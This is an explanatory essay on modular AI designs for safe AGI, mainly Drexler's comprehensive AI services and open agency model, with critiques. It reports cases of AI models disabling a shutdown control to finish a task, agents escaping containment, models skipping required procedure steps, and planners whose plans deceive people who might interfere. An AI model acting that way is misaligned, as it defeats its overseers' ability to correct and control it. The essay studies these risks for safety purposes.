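# Modular and compositional architectures as routes to safe AGI

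## What a modular design specifies, and why it might be safer

A modular or compositional architecture builds an advanced AI system from several components, each with its own job, that exchange defined kinds of message. The usual alternative is a monolithic system, a single trained model that learns, plans, decides and acts without enforced internal boundaries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and some researchers think a modular design could make it safe. They want at least part of the safety to come from how the components fit together, so that less depends on giving one very powerful model exactly the right goals.

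Suppose a county asks an AI system to design a footbridge and order the parts. An engineer could build that system as a single agent with the site survey, a web browser, the county's purchasing account, and an instruction to get a good bridge for as little money as possible. Or she could build it from four components: one that predicts how a structure carries load, one that draws designs, one that checks the drawings against the building code, and one that places orders. Both versions might deliver the same bridge, but they would fail in different ways.

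### How developers train these systems

Either version would probably start from a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio divides the training into two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate text, images and video that people have made. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, as an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from problems with checkable answers, tasks that involve software tools, or the approval of human raters. Whatever supplies the target to imitate or the score is called the training signal. After training, the network continues to behave as if it were still being scored.

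End-to-end training means adjusting all the parts of a system together against one final measure of success. Engineers have good reason to like it, because parts trained together tend to fit each other. *CoDA* (2025), a paper on training language-model agents, points out that a planner and an executor designed separately may not match, and the executor may then fail to follow the plan. If the bridge designer and the buyer are trained together on the final cost, the designer will tend to draw parts that the buyer can find. Most modular safety proposals deliberately give up some of this advantage.

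### Agents and instrumental subgoals

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to have. Agency comes in degrees. Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) breaks it into seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, assigning expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of these to a small degree. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, isn't usually considered an agent, because it takes no action beyond predicting. So a system can be extremely competent, at least in a narrow field, with hardly any agency. Modular designers try to build such competence by spreading the seven capacities over several components, so that no single component has them all.

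The worry about putting the whole set in one place is called instrumental convergence. The single-agent version of the bridge system can't deliver a bridge if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful for the task, even though nobody told it to protect itself. A bigger budget and access to more supplier accounts are useful too. Much the same things would help an agent develop a vaccine or win a chess title. They are called instrumental subgoals, and they are worth having because they help with almost any open-ended final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them for this reason.

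*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes the argument. The model agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and picks whatever gives it the highest expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random, with no bias towards any outcome, and calls a subgoal convergent if most such draws make it rational to pursue. Power is convergent on several definitions. But Tarsney also proves that no convergent notion of power can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so in many situations the theory makes no prediction. It is more informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

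The general thesis does not by itself establish that agents would cause an existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, whereas the conclusion about catastrophe requires agents to avoid shutdown in the particular situations where their actions would lead to one.

On a much smaller scale, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each with an official route and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control to save a half-finished training run. The models took such shortcuts in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. So this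 behaviour is real but uncommon in ordinary working conditions, although there were also more serious incidents in 2026 in which groups of agents escaped their containment.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote two of the modular proposals, agrees in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that a system which persistently pursues unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving itself. But he denies that high capability requires such goals. If he is wrong, and competence always brings open-ended goals, dividing the work would only produce several agents with the same problem.

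### Tools, oracles and agents

The idea of keeping the competence and dropping the agency is older than today's language models. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of AGI. One of his complaints was that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. (The writer Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to Karnofsky's discussions with the programmer Jaan Tallinn in 2011.)

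Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. In his account, a tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and presents the calculation to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. A programmer who can find where the calculation ends and the execution begins can replace "execute" with "display". Karnofsky thought the result would be far safer, because nothing in the program would lead it to trick the user.

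Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided the possibilities more finely. According to Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue possibly long-range objectives. An oracle might be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, or it might be a full agent that can act only by giving answers. To distinguish these very different systems, the guide suggests two separate scales, one for how far the system pursues goals and one for how much say people have over what it does.

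The guide quotes an objection to all such schemes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute. He held that answering a hard question means deciding what to learn and how to think about it, and that this already takes goals. Constant human oversight may also cost too much for such systems to compete commercially with more autonomous ones.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on a particular kind of software. In a route planner, programmers write the calculating and the executing as separate pieces of code. When developers train a large network end to end to get things done, nobody writes those steps, so there may be no line of code to edit. A modular architecture restores the separation between calculating and executing, and usually adds several others.

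### What a framework fixes

Most work on safe modular AI consists of frameworks, which are easy to mistake for more finished designs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) uses neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a brain: the task it solves, the algorithm it uses, and how its physical machinery carries out that algorithm. A safety framework mostly describes the task, dividing a large job into smaller ones without specifying the algorithms. A training recipe is more detailed and specifies the data, the size of the model and the order of the training steps, while a finished program is ready to run.

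Nobody can run or benchmark a modular framework until someone supplies its components. Before then, its designers can still claim that any components meeting certain conditions will form a system with a particular property. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), on programs that combine a learned predictor with a conventional algorithm, warns that swapping in a new model preserves a proven guarantee only if the proof covers arbitrary predictions or the new model satisfies every assumption in the proof.

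For the claim to mean anything, a framework has to fix five things:

1. The components, with the job, inputs and outputs of each.
2. The training signal for each component, since this shapes what the component ends up aiming at.
3. The interfaces, meaning the defined set of messages that one component may send to another.
4. Who or what decides, when there are several options or the components disagree.
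5. The fallback, meaning what happens when a check fails, a message makes no sense or a component breaks.

For the footbridge, the first three might look like this.

| Component | Job | Training signal | Messages it may send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load model | Predict stress and sway for a given design | Measurements from real bridges and test rigs | Numbers with error bars, to the designer and the county's engineer |
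| Designer | Draw candidate bridges | Ratings by structural engineers | A drawing and a parts list, to the load model and the code checker |
| Code checker | Compare a drawing with the building code | None: it is an ordinary program | A pass or a list of violations, to the designer and the county's engineer |
| Buyer | Turn a signed parts list into orders | Past purchase orders | Orders under a spending cap, to approved suppliers |

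The load model is a small world model, a component that predicts how the world will develop, including under different actions. The code checker is a gate, because no drawing proceeds without its approval. A scaffold, written in ordinary readable program code, calls the components in turn and passes messages between them. The county's engineer makes the decision by signing one design. If the checker finds a violation or the load model's error bars are too wide, the buyer receives nothing and the file goes back to the engineer.

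The choice of fallback deserves more thought than it usually gets, because what is safe depends on what the system controls. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives the example of a system that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric service vehicles. When a battery runs hot, a planner proposes an explanation and a remedy, other components check and simulate the proposal, and a supervisor may then authorise a reversible cut in power. If any check fails, the system leaves the vehicle alone, writes a short explanation and calls a human. Taking no action also works for a steel order, but it is dangerous for a drone in mid-air. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes robots and drones that instead switch to a verified safety controller as soon as a learned component leaves its tested range.

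The change from one model to several can be written in a few lines. In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), the monolithic agent has an internal state *b*, which each new observation updates, and a single policy π that turns the state into an action: *a* = π(*b*). GRACE, the architecture in the title, replaces π with three modules:

```
permitted = MoralModule(observation)
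proposed  = DecisionModule(permitted, observation)
action    = Guard(proposed, permitted, observation)
```

The moral module determines which kinds of action are permissible, the decision module picks one, and the guard checks whether that choice is in the permitted set before the system acts. An auditor can read both the permitted set and the choice, whereas π had no intermediate results to inspect between the state and the action.

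### Three kinds of separation

Designers can separate the components of a modular system by training, by permissions at run time, or by role only, and these methods give very different levels of protection. A diagram of the system doesn't show how separate the components are. Drexler says that his open agency model describes roles and relationships, and that large, highly capable models could in principle fill any or all of the roles.

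Separation by training means that each component has its own parameters and training signal, and that no component's training depends on what happens later in the process. This affects what a component learns to aim for. If the designer's score never depends on whether the county places an order, training doesn't push it to produce drawings that look better to the engineer than they are. Separate training doesn't restrict access, however, so a designer that holds the purchasing password can still spend money by mistake or because an outsider has fooled it. Separation can also be partial, as when two components start from the same foundation model and then get different further training.

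Separation by permissions works at run time, regardless of how the model was trained. *Parallax* (2026) describes a strict version, modelled on a security technique from the remote-login program OpenSSH. The process that contains the language model has no access to files, the network or the command line. It can only send proposed actions through a defined interface to a second process, and only validated actions reach the part that executes them. As long as the software boundary holds, the model cannot run an action that fails validation. The boundary does not change the model's aims, though, and a harmful proposal that looks acceptable will still get through.

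Modules separated only by role are one model given several sets of instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how little this can help. The company had its Claude model run a small office shop, then added a "CEO" agent, built on the same model, to impose financial discipline. The CEO approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member stepped in. Anthropic attributes this to blind spots the two agents shared. Another agent, which handled only custom merchandise, did better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly distinct. The project also separated by permission, giving the shopkeeper no access to a payment interface, so a human had to approve its purchases.

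*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compares asking a model to follow a procedure with making it do so. In 15,475 trials on business procedures, four models either received the whole procedure in their instructions or had a server release it one step at a time. When given the whole procedure, the models reached a correct answer without properly following it in 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. In one area, checks on business customers, they reached 31% to 49% of their correct answers this way. Step-by-step release cut the overall rate to between 0.2% and 0.3% of trials.

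Schabert and Peters acknowledge that part of that improvement is built into the set-up, because the server withholds each step until the model reports on the previous one. Their usual test also only requires a model to use at least half of the expected tools. When they required every tool, two of the four models did slightly worse when given the instructions step by step than when given them all at once. It is evidently easier to control the order of the work than to make sure the model does all of it.

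### The benefits that designers claim

Advocates of modular designs claim four benefits for dividing a system up.

One reason a modular design might be safer is that each module has narrower competence and authority. The buyer module can't redesign the bridge and the designer module can't spend money, so a fault in either can do less damage and, as *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* puts it, stays local.

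People can also inspect the messages between components. A plan passed from one to another is a document that someone can read and log. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends explicit plans, checklists and traces so that evidence can settle disagreements between roles.

Components can also check one another's work. A component that had no part in making a plan can look for faults in it, and Drexler wants several independent critics for each important decision.

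Finally, the parts are replaceable. As Nowaczyk points out, engineers can strengthen a verifier, a component that checks whether a proposal meets its requirements, without disturbing the planner. The county could also buy a better load model next year and keep everything else.

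## Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed organising all advanced AI as a collection of limited, replaceable services. Much of the report is an argument against Nick Bostrom's picture of superintelligence, in which a single agent improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. Drexler thought AI could reach the same level of ability without anyone building such an agent.

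He called his alternative comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. "Comprehensive" means roughly what "general" means in AGI. Between them the services could do any task, including developing new services, but no single service would need to do everything.

In Drexler's usage, a service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The system normally delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. Translating a contract and driving a passenger to the airport fit this description, but making as much money as possible indefinitely does not.

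The bounds are meant to remove the instrumental subgoals that come with open-ended goals. A system given ten seconds to translate one contract gains nothing from protecting itself or gathering resources, and the effort would only slow it down. Drexler expects power-seeking to continue in the world, because the organisations that use AI services will still pursue money and influence.

### Learning and competence

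People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he already knows what to do. Drexler thinks the standard definitions of superintelligence mix up these two meanings. They describe a machine with superhuman competence, and readers then assume that the machine must also keep learning and changing.

In humans, the ability to learn and the ability to perform tasks usually go together, although an expert who could no longer form long-term memories might still solve hard problems. Software developers often separate the two. They can train a system with a learning algorithm, then freeze it and release it as a fixed product. Even in reinforcement learning, rewards shape the system during training but play no part when it later does its job.

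Self-driving cars show why companies might prefer this arrangement anyway. The manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains a new version centrally, tests it, and sends it to every car, so an individual car doesn't have to learn from its own mistakes. With *N* cars on the road, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in 1/*N* the time one car would need, and each car's share of the training cost is 1/*N*.

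The safety appeal of freezing a system's parameters is that developers deploy the same system they tested. A system that kept learning in use could start to behave differently than it did in tests. Behaviour can still change when parameters are frozen, though, because an agent built on a language model can act quite differently depending on the notes it has kept and the messages it has read. Drexler answers that designers can control memory separately, for instance by restarting a component from the same saved state for every task.

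### How services build services

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepts that this could happen but thinks it doesn't require one system to rewrite itself repeatedly, as the usual account assumes.

He argues that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate AI research, because the tasks of AI research are human tasks too. Research consists of many loosely connected jobs, none of which requires competence at everything. Some people develop training algorithms, while others build benchmarks, search for better network architectures or design chips.

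A research pipeline could consist only of specialised services. One would search for a better network architecture, another would train a network with that architecture, and another would test the result. If the new network were good at finding architectures, the developers could use it to speed up the next search. The technology would keep improving without any system modifying its own code. When Drexler was writing, researchers had already used reinforcement learning to discover better network architectures and training algorithms.

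In this account, the pipeline can produce agents, among other things, but doesn't need them to run. Drexler adds that an AI that could improve itself would first have to be good at AI research, so its owners could use that skill in an ordinary pipeline before they had a dangerous agent.

Drexler acknowledges that if new code automatically replaces the old version, it may be natural to call the process self-modification. Whether a system counts as modifying itself therefore depends partly on where someone draws its boundary. The practical protection comes from the gap between building a new version and installing it, when people can test it.

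Drexler thinks people can keep this protection without slowing basic research if they set objectives and monitor results from outside the loop, and get closely involved only in applications that affect the world directly. But he leaves open what the monitors should look for and how they should intervene. These are the most important details if the pipeline runs much faster than people can read its results.

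### Controlling an opaque component

Drexler's controls apply at the boundaries of each component, where designers can choose its inputs and how much computing power it gets. He doesn't assume that anyone will learn to interpret the inside of a neural network.

A component can't use information that it never received during training or deployment. It may infer some of what is missing, but no system could work out a Wikipedia article from physics data that contained no language. The restriction also applies across a whole system, because a component can't pass on a fact it doesn't have, even in a code that no human understands. In the footbridge example, a load model that has received only structural data can't leak the county's bank details to the designer.

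Limits on resources are supposed to keep a component on its task. Drexler writes that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers want good results from small models that train quickly and run cheaply, and this pressure tends to remove whatever doesn't serve the task.

Designers can also provide a capability through an external tool. If an efficient tool is available during training, training puts little pressure on a component to develop the same ability internally, and people can see when it uses the tool. The pattern of calls may also help people spot problems. A system that organises food production would call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service that synthesises neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

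The information limit is close to a logical truth, but it only helps if developers withhold the information, and today's large language models train on much of what people have written. The argument from resource use is weaker because it only excludes activity that is both resource-intensive and irrelevant to the objective. An off-task habit that uses few resources can survive, and so can a trick that fools the scoring, since it raises the score. Drexler presents all of these as measures to try and adjust with experience, and he doesn't claim that any one of them will be enough.

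### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

Drexler uses machine translation to show that a safe component can have broad knowledge. Translating well can require some knowledge of psychology, sport, chemistry and history, but the task is just to map one string of text to another. It begins when the text arrives and ends when the translation is complete.

Drexler could point to Google's translation networks as working examples. They had trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs and were approaching the quality of average human translators. One network handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than a single-pair model used, and did nearly as well as the best single-pair models. Its internal representations of sentences with the same meaning clustered together regardless of language. The network had apparently learned something about meaning in general, but it was still only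 a translator. Nobody had written a formal definition of translation, because the training data and scoring defined the task implicitly.

Designers can therefore limit a component by restricting either what it knows or what they train it to do. Translation relies entirely on the second method. Drexler expected large systems to contain specialised modules for subjects such as chemistry and history, but he thought engineers would draw soft boundaries between them for efficiency, not to restrict what any module could do.

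Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks resemble translation. Translation is a favourable case, because nobody asks the translator to bring about a result in the world. He warns that the same broad understanding would create enormous risks in an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without constraint.

Broad knowledge could also make other services safer. Drexler suggests training a model to predict human approval, using news, fiction, law, advice columns and perhaps a public game in which people try to fool it. Other services could consult this model before acting. It would predict how people would feel about an outcome, not the outcome itself, so it could reject a plan whose intended results are objectionable but miss one whose harm nobody foresaw.

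### An engineering office made of services

The report's most detailed example is a system for engineering design. Drexler chose it because such a system looks dangerous. A good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk to people, and Bostrom had warned that a question-answering system with such abilities might recruit humans as unwitting tools. Drexler responds by breaking the work into subtasks.

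| Subtask | Receives | Returns | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Speech, sketches, gestures, references to earlier designs | An informal description of what the client wants | The client explains and answers questions |
| Specification | The informal description | Technical objectives and constraints | The client refines the objectives over several rounds |
| Generate and test | Objectives and constraints, including unstated ones | Candidate designs, with simulated performance and scores | Not inside the search itself |
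| Library | New designs | Indexed designs for later projects to reuse | No fixed role |
| Screening and comparison | Finished designs and their competitors | Designs fit for use, with a report of their risks | Clients and regulators read the report |
| Use | A design that someone has built | Records of performance and failures | Users report problems |
| Development of the design system | Advances in basic AI and records from use | Upgraded components | Developers guide and test the upgrades |

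Suppose the county's engineer uses this system to design her footbridge. She says that wheelchair users must be able to cross it and that the county can't afford to repaint it every few years. The conversation service prompts her for the expected number of users and writes a brief, which the specification service turns into maximum slopes, loads and permitted materials. The search then produces designs, simulates them, discards the poor ones and repeats the process. She gets several candidates with their costs and risks, and can change her requirements if she dislikes them all.

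Human engineers already divide the work in much this way, and Drexler argues that a single AGI agent would have to perform the same subtasks internally. In his version the subtasks are visible, and no component has the job of redesigning itself or optimising the state of the world.

The example is vaguer about some of the things a framework must specify. Developers select each component for how well it performs its own task and upgrade it using pooled experience, but Drexler gives no data set or scoring rule for any component. He also doesn't say who must approve a design before it goes into production. The fallbacks are limited too. The system drops options with predictably bad side effects, designs that fail screening go no further, and monitors track failures in use, but Drexler gives no procedure for a component that breaks down or returns nonsense.

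Drexler is more precise about advice, where a design system might be tempted to manipulate its client. Suppose its developers score it by the results of its proposals, and a rejected proposal counts as zero. The expected score for a design is then

*P*(client accepts) × *V*(result if the client accepts).

The system can raise this number by finding a better design, or by describing a mediocre design so attractively that the client accepts it. Drexler proposes scoring on *V* alone, the expected result given that the client accepts. Because this score leaves out the probability of acceptance, persuasion no longer raises it. The system can then offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the client.

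This solution is hard to apply because developers only see results for advice that somebody took. They would need simulations or a statistical correction to score the rest. Drexler also concedes that customers may prefer the persuasive adviser, in which case competition will favour it.

Drexler applies the same approach to biomedical research, in response to Nate Soares's worry about a superintelligence ordered to cure cancer. Separate services would propose experiments, model cells and allocate money, supervised by the doctors, patients and regulators who oversee such work now.

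### Forecasts, advice and concessions

Drexler presents CAIS as both a forecast of AI development and a recommendation. He expects the automation of AI research to continue step by step and the range of services to keep widening. He also expects superintelligent services to come before AGI agents, and he sees little practical reason to build such agents.

Drexler advises developers to stick to this pattern deliberately. He recommends keeping the systems that build AI separate from the systems that people use, having competing proposers and critics work on important problems (which helps only if the components don't collude), and checking plans against models of human approval. He thinks developers are more likely to follow advice that fits what they already do.

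In several places, Drexler combines a prediction with a claim about what is possible, writing that something "will (or readily could)" happen, such as superintelligent services arriving before superintelligent agents. If companies build the agents first, the prediction will be wrong, but he can still reply that they had a better option.

He also concedes more than summaries of the report tend to suggest. A comprehensive set of services includes the service of building dangerous agents, so CAIS would lower the barrier to AGI. Since many people dream of building AGI, he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents. Services could also help criminals, disrupt labour markets and military security, and supply people with harmful, addictive products.

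Linked services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need further study. His main hope for dealing with agents that people build on purpose is that superintelligent advice and security services will already be in place when those agents appear.

### The arguments of 2019

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, remained sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions after several conversations with him. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) sums up his objections as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Someone or something must also assemble the services for any new task. This overseer needs a broad understanding of the world, and if it has its own goals, it can use all the other services to pursue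 them.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, had published a summary of the report that month under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He replied to Ngo that a system can have broad understanding and still perform a bounded task, as in translation, and that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The two agreed that the real dispute was whether a system divided this way could compete.

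They disagreed about human control as well. Shah expected people to stay in charge of important decisions while AI advisers did most of the thinking, rather as he follows Google Maps but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. To Ngo this sounded like an AI running the company while a human waits beside the stop button. (Drexler's own chapter on competitive pressure is closer to Shah's view.)

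Ngo also asked what a service would do if it found a way to seize more resources within its bounds. Shah accepted that it might seize them, but said the hope is that a short enough time limit leaves no way to grab a lot of resources and use them productively.

A more damaging exchange took place under Shah's summary. Shah had suggested dividing a long task between a planner, which thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and an executor, which carries out the next step. He argued that because both are bounded, the combination would have no instrumental subgoals. A reader asked what would happen if someone requested a plan to cure cancer. A one-hour limit would not stop the planner from writing a plan that involves deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah admitted he had been wrong and said the subgoals would be in the plan instead of in the service.

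He still thought this was an improvement, because people can read a plan before anyone carries it out, though the reader had already pointed out that somebody in a hurry could remove the human review. The same problem affects Drexler's engineering office, where a structure designed in a week may stand for a century, so limiting how long a component works does not limit the effects of what it makes.

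The reader also doubted that there would be time to prepare defences, since someone might connect a few of these capable services into an agent straight away. Shah thought that very long-term planning might need a conceptual breakthrough, because existing methods produced systems that optimise over short periods. But he agreed that this point was crucial and that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone. In emails that Shah posted, Drexler attributed the belief that agents are more flexible and efficient to an illusion of simplicity. He argued that an agent seems simple because its machinery is hidden in a box.

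Another dispute concerned which services would arrive first. One commenter suspected that dangerous services, such as those that solve technical problems, could be fairly narrow, while services that reduce risk would often need general judgement. In that case, the dangerous services would tend to arrive earlier. Drexler's report does not include a detailed timetable to compare with this prediction.

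### Lumps and foundation models

In *How lumpy AI services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) considered whether AI services would come in small pieces or large lumps. He began with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to leave each industry with one monopolist. If AI advances through many small improvements, many suppliers can each provide some of the services, but one enormous advance could let its owner provide most of them at once.

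According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expected AI to advance through small improvements and thought it unlikely that a sudden jump would bring human-level AI without much warning. He also thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong.

OpenAI published its GPT-2 language model a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that the report had missed the importance of foundation models, and that these were the lump Hanson had not expected. Barnett had read CAIS as describing a future in which developers train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation gradually spreads through the economy. He acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this.

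His objection was about cost. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will work through them slowly. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Once somebody has paid for the general model, nearly everything else becomes cheap to automate at about the same time.

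Barnett drew two conclusions that bear on safety. First, AI development becomes concentrated, because only a few companies can afford to train the best foundation models. Second, most services will be built on a handful of base models, so a flaw in one may appear throughout the economy. He thought the concentration might make development easier to control, which would roughly offset the risk from shared flaws. He still expected some specialisation, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

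Drexler revisited his report the same year and conceded a good deal. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single technology now provided translation, medical answers and computer code. General agents also seemed easier to build than he had thought. He accepted that language models had considerably, though not decisively, weakened his argument that an AGI agent would be more complicated than a set of services.

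He still thought the abstract model fitted. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, so a general model can fill a specialized role. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than structured systems of equal ability.

Barnett was right about how developers produce capabilities, and Drexler has a reasonable case about how they could organise them afterwards. But deriving services from the same general model still weakens CAIS as a safety proposal. Each service contains a vast amount of information irrelevant to its job, and the services that critique it may come from the same model, which undermines the diversity Drexler wanted.

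### The predictions in late 2026

Drexler's forecast about AI research has held up best. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. This happened gradually, inside ordinary development pipelines, and no single system rewrote itself into superintelligence. But agents built on general models do much of this work, and Drexler had said research did not require such agents.

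Drexler's separation of learning from competence also describes current practice reasonably well, since companies still train a model centrally and release it as a numbered version. The approval models exist too. Language models can predict what people will find acceptable, and developers use such predictions in training.

The prediction that there would be little incentive to build general agents has failed. Companies compete to sell agents that can work for many hours on their own. Drexler could count these as services, because a customer usually gives them a bounded task and his report allowed for agents that provide services. But the same model can do very different tasks, because its developers have trained it by reinforcement learning on many kinds of work. The bounds now come from the assignment and the surrounding software, rather than from the training as in the translation example.

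In 2023 Drexler also took some comfort in how much language models learn from text, because this seemed to reduce the need for extensive reinforcement learning in realistic environments. Developers have since relied heavily on such training. His concessions from 2019, particularly the warning that people would build general agents unless someone prevented it, have held up better than his reassurances.

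None of this refutes CAIS as advice, since companies could still choose to divide up the work and restrict each part. But they would have to do it with general models, and the 2019 report contains little on how to keep roles separate when one model can fill all of them.

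## The open agency model: planners, critics, deciders and executors

By 2023, general language models had made dividing AI by skill less useful. In *The Open Agency Model*, a short post from early that year, Drexler divided it by role instead. He proposed organising AI for large, consequential tasks the way an institution organises people. Several generative models propose plans, and other models criticise them. Executors carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while monitors report progress so that people can revise the plan.

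Drexler's word "agency" means an organisation, as in "space agency", and he contrasts an open agency with an opaque agent that keeps its goals and plans inside itself. (David Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, from December 2022, is a different design that relies on formal proofs.)

The idea came from how people already used language models and image generators. They described what they wanted, got several outputs and threw most of them away. Drexler thinks people can treat AI-generated plans the same way, since a plan isn't carried out unless someone adopts it.

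He recommends an agency for jobs that already take many skills over a long time, such as developing a drug or building a factory. A single AI agent is enough for tasks in which one person can make fast decisions alone, such as driving a car or playing chess.

### Building a factory

Drexler mentions the factory but doesn't work through it, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose a company wants a plant that makes heat pumps.

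The directors begin with a brief that gives the number of heat pumps they want per year, a budget of £200 million, an opening date three years away, and the floor plan of an older plant. Drexler would call all of this a prompt, a term he uses broadly to include goals, budget limits, sketches and precedents.

Several planning models receive the brief, and each returns a plan with a site, a layout, a schedule, a list of contracts, and dates for reviewing progress. Each plan must be explicit enough for other components to act on, which gives people at least a chance of reading it too. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations.

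The critics send the planners a list of faults in the plans. One critic might find that the cheapest site floods, and another that a plan needs more electricity than the local grid can supply. The planners revise the plans, and the directors get the remaining ones with a comparison of costs and risks.

When the directors sign a plan, it becomes a set of work orders. The order for the foundations might give one executor £6 million, four months, a list of approved suppliers and no authority over anything else. The executor sends its invoices and test results to a monitor, which compares them with the plan. If the ground is softer than the survey indicated, the monitor warns the directors that the foundations will cost more. The directors can then pay for deeper piles, ask the planners for a new layout, or stop.

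So the normal response to a problem is to revise the plan. Drexler doesn't say what should happen if a monitor misses the overrun or if two critics contradict each other. He also says very little about training, apart from a footnote suggesting that reinforcement learning from human feedback could adapt general models to their roles.

The original post was also unclear about the directors' role. One reader thought that waiting for people would make an agency too slow to defeat a hostile AI, and pointed out that nobody could oversee every machine in a nanotechnology project. Another replied that some arrows in Drexler's diagram bypassed the humans, so a model of human preferences could evaluate the plans in real time, and expected the cross-checking to take perhaps 10 to 20 times as much hardware. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) has people choose the plans, while AI advisers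 compete to point out problems.

This makes the directors a bottleneck, and they will be tempted to delegate. In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic finds much of Drexler's institutional approach sensible, but he also plans to build "lieutenant agents" that would assign work to his other agents while he sleeps. These agents would take over part of the decider's job.

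### Capable systems in limited roles

Drexler argues that the members of an open agency need not be narrow specialists, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". He thinks greater ability would improve the work in every role. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he specifies that an executor's limits apply to its authority and resources, not its capability. The executor that orders the foundations might know enough to run the whole company, but it still has only £6 million and four months.

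The open agency model suits general models better than the 2019 report did, because components with knowledge beyond their jobs can still fill its roles. In June 2025 Drexler wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role.

The same underlying model can also fill several roles, perhaps with only different instructions for each. This is less expensive than training the components separately, but it separates them much less. If one model both writes the factory plan and reviews it, a mistaken belief about flood risk can easily go uncorrected. Anthropic's office shop had this problem when the "CEO" agent shared the shopkeeper's blind spots.

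Designers could do better by taking critics from different developers and denying the planners access to the company's bank account. Drexler asks for diverse, independent critics and argues that components in opposed roles are unlikely to collude. But he never says how different two components must be to count as independent, so a company could follow his diagram faithfully and get very little protection.

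### Why bounded tasks might not lead to power-seeking

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler points out that the argument for instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, a condition that many discussions leave out.

He doesn't expect training to supply such goals by default. Evolution eliminated animals that failed to preserve themselves, so a drive to survive underlies everything else animals do. Developers adjust a model's parameters to make it perform tasks well, not to make it preserve itself.

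The assignment doesn't give the foundations executor an open-ended goal either, because the task ends once the foundations are built. The executor succeeds by finishing the specified work within its time and budget, and it does better by spending less.

Drexler makes a similar argument about corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because the changed agent would no longer pursue it. A planner in an open agency gets its goal in a prompt, and a different prompt will produce different plans. Sensible plans also include ways to revise them, so Drexler regards a change of course as part of carrying out the plan.

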